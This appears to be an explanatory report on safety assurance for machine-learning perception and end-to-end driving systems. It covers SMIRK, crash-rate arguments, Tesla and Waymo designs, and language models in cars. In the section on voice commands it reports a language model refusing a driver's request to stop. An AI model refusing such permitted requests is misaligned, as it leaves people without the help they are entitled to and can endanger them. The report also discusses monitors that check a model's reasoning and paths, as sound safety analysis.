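| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the check for unfamiliar input, SMIRK would fail the limit on false detections. The check rejected all the basic shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians and raised the miss rate within 50 metres about eighteenfold. SMIRK ignores a rejected object in all later images, so a wrong rejection is permanent.

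The published details show two problems with the claim that SMIRK meets all its requirements. First, the written requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences. The test allowed 3 percent, so SMIRK's result of 2.3 percent passed the test but did not meet the written requirement.

The second problem is that SMIRK handles one group badly, which the average hides. The check for unfamiliar input caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved one figure, a male road worker. There were about 30,700 images of each figure at that range, so SMIRK missed the road worker in more than 8 percent of his images, above the 7 percent limit. This is probably because none of the three figures used for training wore work clothes. The road worker appeared only in the verification images, which met the data requirement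 but did not help train the networks. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately, because children accounted for the most errors before the check was applied, and found that SMIRK met its limits for them.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity for all 25 pedestrians, including the road worker in four drives, and did not brake for any of the 13 other objects. Even if it failed for the road worker in 8 percent of encounters, it would pass all four drives about 72 percent of the time. The car still hit two of the pedestrians because they started only 15 and 20 metres ahead. In one of these collisions, it had barely slowed from 58 km/h. SMIRK met its requirement to brake in both cases, but meeting it does not guarantee that the pedestrian survives.

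Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Almost nothing except the clouds varies in the simulated scenes, so the network has been exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. All the basic shapes share one simplified radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the simulated drives. The check for unfamiliar input was so unreliable at close range that the researchers switched it off within 10 metres. Even with these simplifications, the safety case is large, and a carmaker would need a much larger one for a city.

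### From a crash rate to a missed frame

No calculation connects SMIRK's limits to harm, and Salay and colleagues found the same gap elsewhere. For example, the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images, but they don't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

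To make the connection, Salay and colleagues start with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and divide it among hazards, much as BMW does, but they continue down to single camera or lidar frames. For each hazard, they multiply three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(dangerous misses | scenario) × P(crash | both)

The middle term depends on the network. "Dangerous misses" are sequences of errors long enough to make the car do something hazardous, and engineers work out how long that is from the rest of the vehicle.

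Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and detects it with lidar ten times a second. The tracking software remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. From physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is

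Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. They measured *p* on real street scenes from Karlsruhe and used the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval:

| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

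Combining the two gives about 1 dangerous approach in 10,000. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues also assume that junctions are 500 metres apart, that each has a stopped car, and that 14 misses always cause a crash. The upper limit on the crash rate is then one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. The true rate may be far lower, but a team with only this evidence could not release the car.

The calculation also shows that the next step is to test more crowded scenes. They make up less than 5 percent of driving in this example but almost 90 percent of the calculated risk, mainly because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames to test. If they tested as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the measured rate stayed the same, the upper limit on risk would fall more than eightfold without any change to the detector.

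Engineers can also work backwards to set a requirement for the network. If they allow a dangerous sequence in at most one approach in a million, the miss rate per frame must be no more than about 5.4 percent. After retraining, they only need to repeat the frame tests and recalculate, because the scenarios and the rest of the argument stay the same.

Average precision on a test set cannot replace this calculation. It counts a missed car on the far side of a junction the same as one straight ahead and, like the 95 percent target for stop signs, does not show whether the misses are concentrated in a few approaches. It also depends on box overlap, which can be misleading. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) points out that a box that cuts off part of a pedestrian can score higher than an oversized box that covers all of them.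 A box covering nine-tenths of a person's width scores 0.9, while one twice as wide as the person scores 0.5. If the car's planning software leaves no margin around boxes, the first is dangerous and the second is safe.

The calculation's greatest weakness is that it assumes misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is not valid for unusual cars, because a detector that fails to recognise one in the first frame will probably miss it in all the others. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 has a shape that the detector never recognises. The average miss rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but one approach in 1,000 is now dangerous, which is ten times the calculated limit. Salay and colleagues propose a separate formula for unusual cars, but a team would first have to find out which cars are unusual for its detector. The example also covers only one hazard and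 does not assess the risk from any others.

### What KI Absicherung tried

KI Absicherung, a German research project with carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, worked on the safety argument for neural networks that detect pedestrians. Its researchers began with a "safety contract", which sets out what the network must achieve and what can be assumed about its surroundings, such as the quality of the camera signal. They accepted that the network would make errors and looked for evidence that these were rare enough, or that other parts of the car would catch them.

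They sorted this evidence into four categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Remaining failure rate | Share of pedestrians missed on a test set |
| Specific weaknesses | Loss of performance in artificial rain or blur |
| Measures during development | Coverage of the training data, tools for analysing errors |
| Measures during operation | Detection of unfamiliar input, uncertainty estimates |

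The categories support each other. For example, a low miss rate on a test set is weak evidence if small changes to the images make the detector fail, so a robustness test helps the team judge how much to trust the miss rate.

The researchers also wanted proof that each measure worked before anyone used it in a safety case. A machine learning developer, a data engineer, a test engineer and a safety engineer would together choose a measure, design a test of its effect, and combine or replace measures that had too little effect. In one example, an analyst used an interactive tool to plot detection quality against the size of pedestrians in the image. Pedestrians who appeared larger were generally easier to detect, but some of them were detected poorly, and several of these were riding bicycles. The team could then test whether the detector had a general problem with cyclists.

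The researchers put the results into goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that connects each safety goal to the reasoning and evidence below it. SMIRK's safety case uses the same notation. The notation does not show how much evidence is enough. The researchers left open how to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other, how to show that tests cover the operational design domain, and what remaining risk society would accept. Kläs and colleagues reviewed one of the project's early papers and found that it did not explain in detail how evidence from each measure would fit into the safety argument.

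### How sure an assessor can be

Even a complete argument can be wrong, so an assessor also needs a way to express confidence in it. The usual method is qualitative review. The SMIRK project held two formal inspections, one of its requirements and one of its data specification, in which reviewers worked alone and then compared their findings. The inspections led to new requirements, including the one that SMIRK must detect pedestrians whatever their appearance. People also reviewed the later test results, but the mismatch between the limits of 1 and 3 percent remained in the published paper.

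Probabilities give a more precise measure of the doubt that comes from testing on a sample. In the stop sign example by Kläs and colleagues, the limit of 0.2 percent equals 200 misses in 100,000 test images, but the team needs fewer than 149 to be 99.99 percent confident of meeting it. That margin allows for luck in the choice of images, but not for differences between the test images and the roads where the car will drive.

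Belief functions, from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, let an assessor leave part of a judgement undecided. Suppose image tests give the assessor 90 percent belief that a detector is safe enough, and the other 10 percent stays undecided because the tests may be unreliable. If driving tests also give 90 percent, the theory's combination rule produces a combined belief of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99 percent.

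This result is right only if the two kinds of test would be unreliable for unrelated reasons. Now suppose that both use the same simulator, as they did for SMIRK, and that there is a 5 percent chance that the simulator is too unrealistic for either to count. Each kind of test still has a 10 percent chance of being unreliable, but the chance that both are unreliable is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

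The combined belief is therefore about 94.7 percent, and the remaining doubt is five times as large as the assessor thought.

A missing step in the argument can be even more misleading. Cheng and colleagues wanted to argue that a detector's boxes would always cover pedestrians if software enlarged the boxes by a fixed amount. Their two premises were that the enlarged boxes covered every label in the training data and that the training data represented the road. An assessor fully convinced of both might report 100 percent confidence in the conclusion. But when the researchers wrote the argument in formal logic, they found that the conclusion did not follow, because nobody had stated that the labels covered the pedestrians. They conclude that a combined confidence figure is only an upper bound unless the argument is logically complete.

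Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method includes a search for such gaps. Engineers look for "defeaters", or reasons why an argument could fail, and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as SMIRK's high miss rate for the road worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as SMIRK's test images all coming from a simulator. The goal is a conclusion that no credible new information would change.

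This guards against overconfidence better than a single number does, because it would lead the assessor in the example above to ask whether the two kinds of test share a simulator. But a team can only answer the defeaters it thinks of. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from defeaters as a research topic and expect that people will often just judge whether the remaining doubts still matter.

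*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and the driving software company Wayve, adds a checklist to make the search more complete. It divides development, testing and operation into 15 stages and examines each for six factors, including people, tools, methods and measurements, which gives at least 90 topics for the safety argument to cover. Such a checklist could prompt the SMIRK team to question its simulator, but the team would still have to decide how realistic a simulator needs to be.

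### A safety case for a car on sale

The best test of these arguments would be a complete, public safety case for an ML component in a production car, which outsiders could compare with the car's record on the road. None of the examples above qualifies. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, the stop sign example for ISO/PAS 8800 is an illustration, and BMW's engineers published their method with invented numbers. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving vehicles, published a safety case framework in 2021, but Salay and colleagues found that its claims were high-level. One of the most detailed is that the systems engineering process is "appropriate for safety critical design".

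The SMIRK project's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even though its system will never be in a car. To publish, Borg and colleagues had to make it largely impossible to trace who had contributed what, and they warn that legal discussions can stall such research completely. A carmaker with customers on the road has far more to lose, especially if a lawyer could quote the defeaters that its engineers had listed and accepted.

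Regulators and hired assessors can read a confidential safety case, but fewer people can look for its mistakes. The problems with SMIRK's five-image limit and its road worker are visible only because the requirements and detailed counts are public. A carmaker could publish the safety case for a detector it has already replaced, along with the errors the detector made in service, at less legal risk than for a current one. Other engineers could then check whether the safety case had predicted those errors.

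## Whether the approach survives end-to-end driving and language models

Borg and colleagues could write a safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian detector because the detector has one specified function in a fixed design, between a radar and ordinary braking code. Most proposals for fitting machine learning into ISO 26262 assume a design like this. In end-to-end driving, one trained model turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands, and no part of the model is separately specified to detect pedestrians.

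### A network without units

ISO 26262 calls for a hierarchy of software components, so that assessors can understand a complex system piece by piece and engineers can combine proofs about the pieces. In 2017, Salay and colleagues considered a network that steered directly from raw sensor data, with no separate lane detection or path planning. They concluded that it has no units in the standard's sense, because nobody develops any part of it independently.

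A network's neurons take on their functions during training, and retraining on slightly different data can change those functions arbitrarily. Researchers might find a group of neurons that responds to lane markings and treat it as a unit, but after an update, the neurons an assessor approved as a lane detector might do something else. The layers and their connections stay the same, but they are only a general-purpose framework for whatever the network learns.

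Salay and colleagues also cite evidence that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more data. As a simplified example, suppose safe driving depends on five features of a scene, each with ten variants. Five separate components could learn from 50 examples in total, one per variant, whereas a network that needed an example of every combination would require 100,000. Real networks can often handle combinations they were not trained on, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

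Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO allow machine learning only inside components. This would not fully solve the problem, because a single component can be so large that it does most of the driving. ISO 26262 limits component size, but the limit is hard to apply to a network whose complexity nobody can easily judge.

### What companies put around the model

Companies have built end-to-end systems anyway. Tesla abandoned its modular code, although its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said it was "so much easier to debug". He says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that Tesla switched because human values were very difficult to write as code. When the chipmaker NVIDIA launched a safety system for self-driving cars in March 2025, its lead researcher in the field, Marco Pavone, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional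 compositional design and verification". This is essentially the objection from 2017, but NVIDIA responded by adding safeguards around the model.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has the most conventional of these safeguards. In January 2026, NVIDIA described the car's software as an end-to-end driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. For robotaxis, NVIDIA also offers rule-based functions that engineers can design to stay within defined limits. This software needs its own perception, as any pedestrian monitor does.

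Waymo trains its driving model end to end but does not use it as a single black box. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also outputs a readable list of objects and a description of the road, which the car can use to check a planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warns that competitors' single end-to-end systems introduce risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in making this warning, but its own design is consistent with it.

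Waymo's validation layer also uses AI, so it is not a conventional monitor. An assessor would have to approve this layer too, and find out how much it shares with the driving model. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to the company's 2025 description, the driving model produces signals for validating paths. If the model and the layer relied on the same list of objects, neither would account for a pedestrian missing from it.

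Other companies rely on a human driver to supervise the system. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving, began offering rides through Uber in London in September 2026 with a trained, licensed driver supervising each car, according to IoT Insider. Its chief executive told Sequoia Capital in an interview that Wayve needs an architecture that is still end-to-end but also functionally safe, with a "robust behavioral safety case". Such a case would base the safety argument on the behavior of the whole car rather than of its individual parts.

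### An exemption for Tesla

Tesla's FSD Supervised also requires an attentive driver. To sell it in Europe, Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for technologies incompatible with existing rules. Tesla's public evidence file, *Article 39*, describes its network's way of choosing a path as "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". For example, Tesla asked for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic.

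The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, acknowledges in its slides *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) that engineers sometimes cannot hold an end-to-end model to specific limits, and that traditional tests are harder to repeat. A manufacturer must show that the car is at least as safe as one that meets the rules. RDW's process includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of the safety concept, simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after approval. Most of these steps do not require the model to have separate components.

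RDW issued a provisional approval for FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), which was still assessing the system for Finland in June. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and a comparison of data from Tesla cars with and without the system. RDW stresses that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

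The approval shows that an authority can assess an end-to-end system without dividing it into parts. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could drive without supervision. Tesla attributes the system's safety to driver monitoring, system limits, driver education and warnings as well as to the network. The system's crash rates therefore measure the driver and the network together. Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day.

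### Finding units inside a network

Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800 covers part of this problem in about three pages of optional guidance on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. The document also has a clause that matches the levels of description in ISO 26262 with those used for AI. Engineers need such boundaries to decide which standard applies and what to test separately.

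Every way of drawing these boundaries inside a neural network has a drawback. Engineers can test a single neuron thoroughly, but no safety requirement refers to it, while the whole network has safety requirements but is too large to review as one unit. Engineers could compromise by choosing groups of layers with a stated output. For example, a network might have a shared part that processes images, followed by separate branches that report pedestrians, lanes and a path. Engineers could test the pedestrian branch much like an ordinary detector, but retraining the shared part to improve lane detection could change which pedestrians the branch finds.

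Waymo's readable outputs offer boundaries of this kind. But the parts of its model also exchange learned internal numbers, which can carry information that is not in the object list, so a correct list does not prove that the model used it to plan the path. The model could list a pedestrian and still plan a path through them, so engineers need to check the path too.

### Language models in the car

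Language models add a further difficulty, because a carmaker may not have trained the model it uses. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, divides assurance between the "upstream" developer of a general-purpose model, who controls its training data and general behaviour, and the "downstream" carmaker. The carmaker has to show that the model is safe in a particular vehicle, often without access to the data or the weights. Retraining the model may not help, since earlier research found that even harmless-looking training data can have unintended effects.

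The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source research system in which a driver speaks a command, one program transcribes it, and a language model selects a script that operates the vehicle. They spoke the same 30 commands to four versions of the system, each with a different language model, and measured the delay from speech to response:

| Language model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h in the longest delay |
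|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105.1 s | about 1,460 m |

Delay is a familiar engineering problem, and the researchers assign it to ISO 21448. They conclude that models that reason at length before answering are "entirely unsuitable" for cars. That conclusion is too broad, because the acceptable delay depends on the task. Waymo agrees that vision-language models, which interpret images and text, are too slow for real-time control, but it uses one for judgements that can take longer while a faster system controls the car. Such a model might recognise a burning vehicle ahead and suggest another route, where a delay of a few seconds can be acceptable.

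The researchers classify other failures as problems of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour in line with human values and with the expected human intent of the system. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Such a refusal is dangerous in a moving car, though it may be the cautious response in a chat window. In another run, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription was empty and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left lane.

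The test used only 30 commands, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often. The refusal came from the oldest model, while the other three stopped the car. Newer models have since replaced all four. A simple keyword rule also chose the correct response to "stop", so a carmaker could handle urgent commands in ordinary code. The rule would not work for every command, because it responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change.

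The researchers mainly criticise the standards for offering incomplete remedies. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. It suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, training with a reward for good behaviour, and robustness testing. A carmaker with no control over training can test the model and give it written instructions, but the instructions work only if the model follows them. The researchers also found it unclear how a safety monitor for value alignment would work.

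Existing monitors do not fill this gap. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that monitors based on distance and speed are not designed to catch errors of meaning. If a driver asks to turn right and the car turns left into an empty street, it may still keep a safe distance from everything around it. The paper tests a monitor that checks for wrong directions at junctions. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a model's path matches its written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model chose the path.

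*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case focused on the instructions given to SimLingo, a simulated driving system that produces a path from camera images and spoken-style instructions. For each of nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing, the safety case has to show that the system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The second requirement matters because a system that rejected everything would meet the first. The hazard analysis lists functions of the whole system, so it does not depend on dividing the system into internal units. But one of these functions is to process camera information "properly", a word engineers would have to define much more precisely before they could test the function.

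### A hazard without an ASIL

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, published by Qualcomm engineers in February 2026, argues for analysing AI components under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 together. Its example is a perception component, not an end-to-end model or a language model. The component checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel.

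In the example, the car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway. The component wrongly places it on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The engineers rate the resulting collision S2, E2 and C2. These ratings sum to 6, so ISO 26262 assigns the hazard only QM. ISO 21448 still requires the engineers to assess the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

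They then derive sample requirements for the component. It must be right at least 99 percent of the time and wrong at most once in ten hours. The second requirement is far stricter. At five answers a second, the component gives 180,000 answers in ten hours, so the 99 percent requirement alone would allow 1,800 errors. The numbers are only illustrative.

This argument also applies to end-to-end models with monitors. If a monitor carries the whole ASIL requirement, the driving model may stay at QM, but the carmaker still has to examine the model's functional insufficiencies because some of its errors can affect safety.

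### Which views need separate parts

Adapting ISO 26262 technique by technique depends most on the system having separable components. Engineers can still rate the hazards of an end-to-end system and run black-box tests on the whole of it. But more than half of the software techniques in Part 6 concern the architecture that connects separate units. If one model does nearly all the driving, these techniques apply only to the small amount of code around it.

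A project-specific assurance argument is more flexible, because a team can treat the whole driving model as the AI system under ISO/PAS 8800. Refining the requirements is difficult, though. A stop sign detector can have its own detection target, but an end-to-end model may have no output for signs. The team can set a requirement that the car stops and then test it, but a failed test does not show whether the model missed the sign, misjudged the distance or planned badly.

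A monitor can check a driving model that isn't divided into separate parts, as long as the model's inputs and outputs are clearly defined. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the planner as a black box. Its monitor receives a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and marks the path as safe, unsafe or possibly either. Conformal prediction limits the share of unsafe paths the monitor misses, but this guarantee can fail when conditions change. The design can still be used with end-to-end driving, but an assessor has to approve a vision-language model as the monitor. A conventional monitor avoids that problem but may miss semantic errors.

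Predicting crashes before release is much easier when the driving system has separate components, though counting crashes does not require them. BMW's method, for example, relies on separate miss rates for each sensor. If one network merges all the sensors, engineers have to test the complete system, which takes far more encounters. The best public crash record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, whose cars have a separate validation layer, so it does not show how safe a fully end-to-end system would be.
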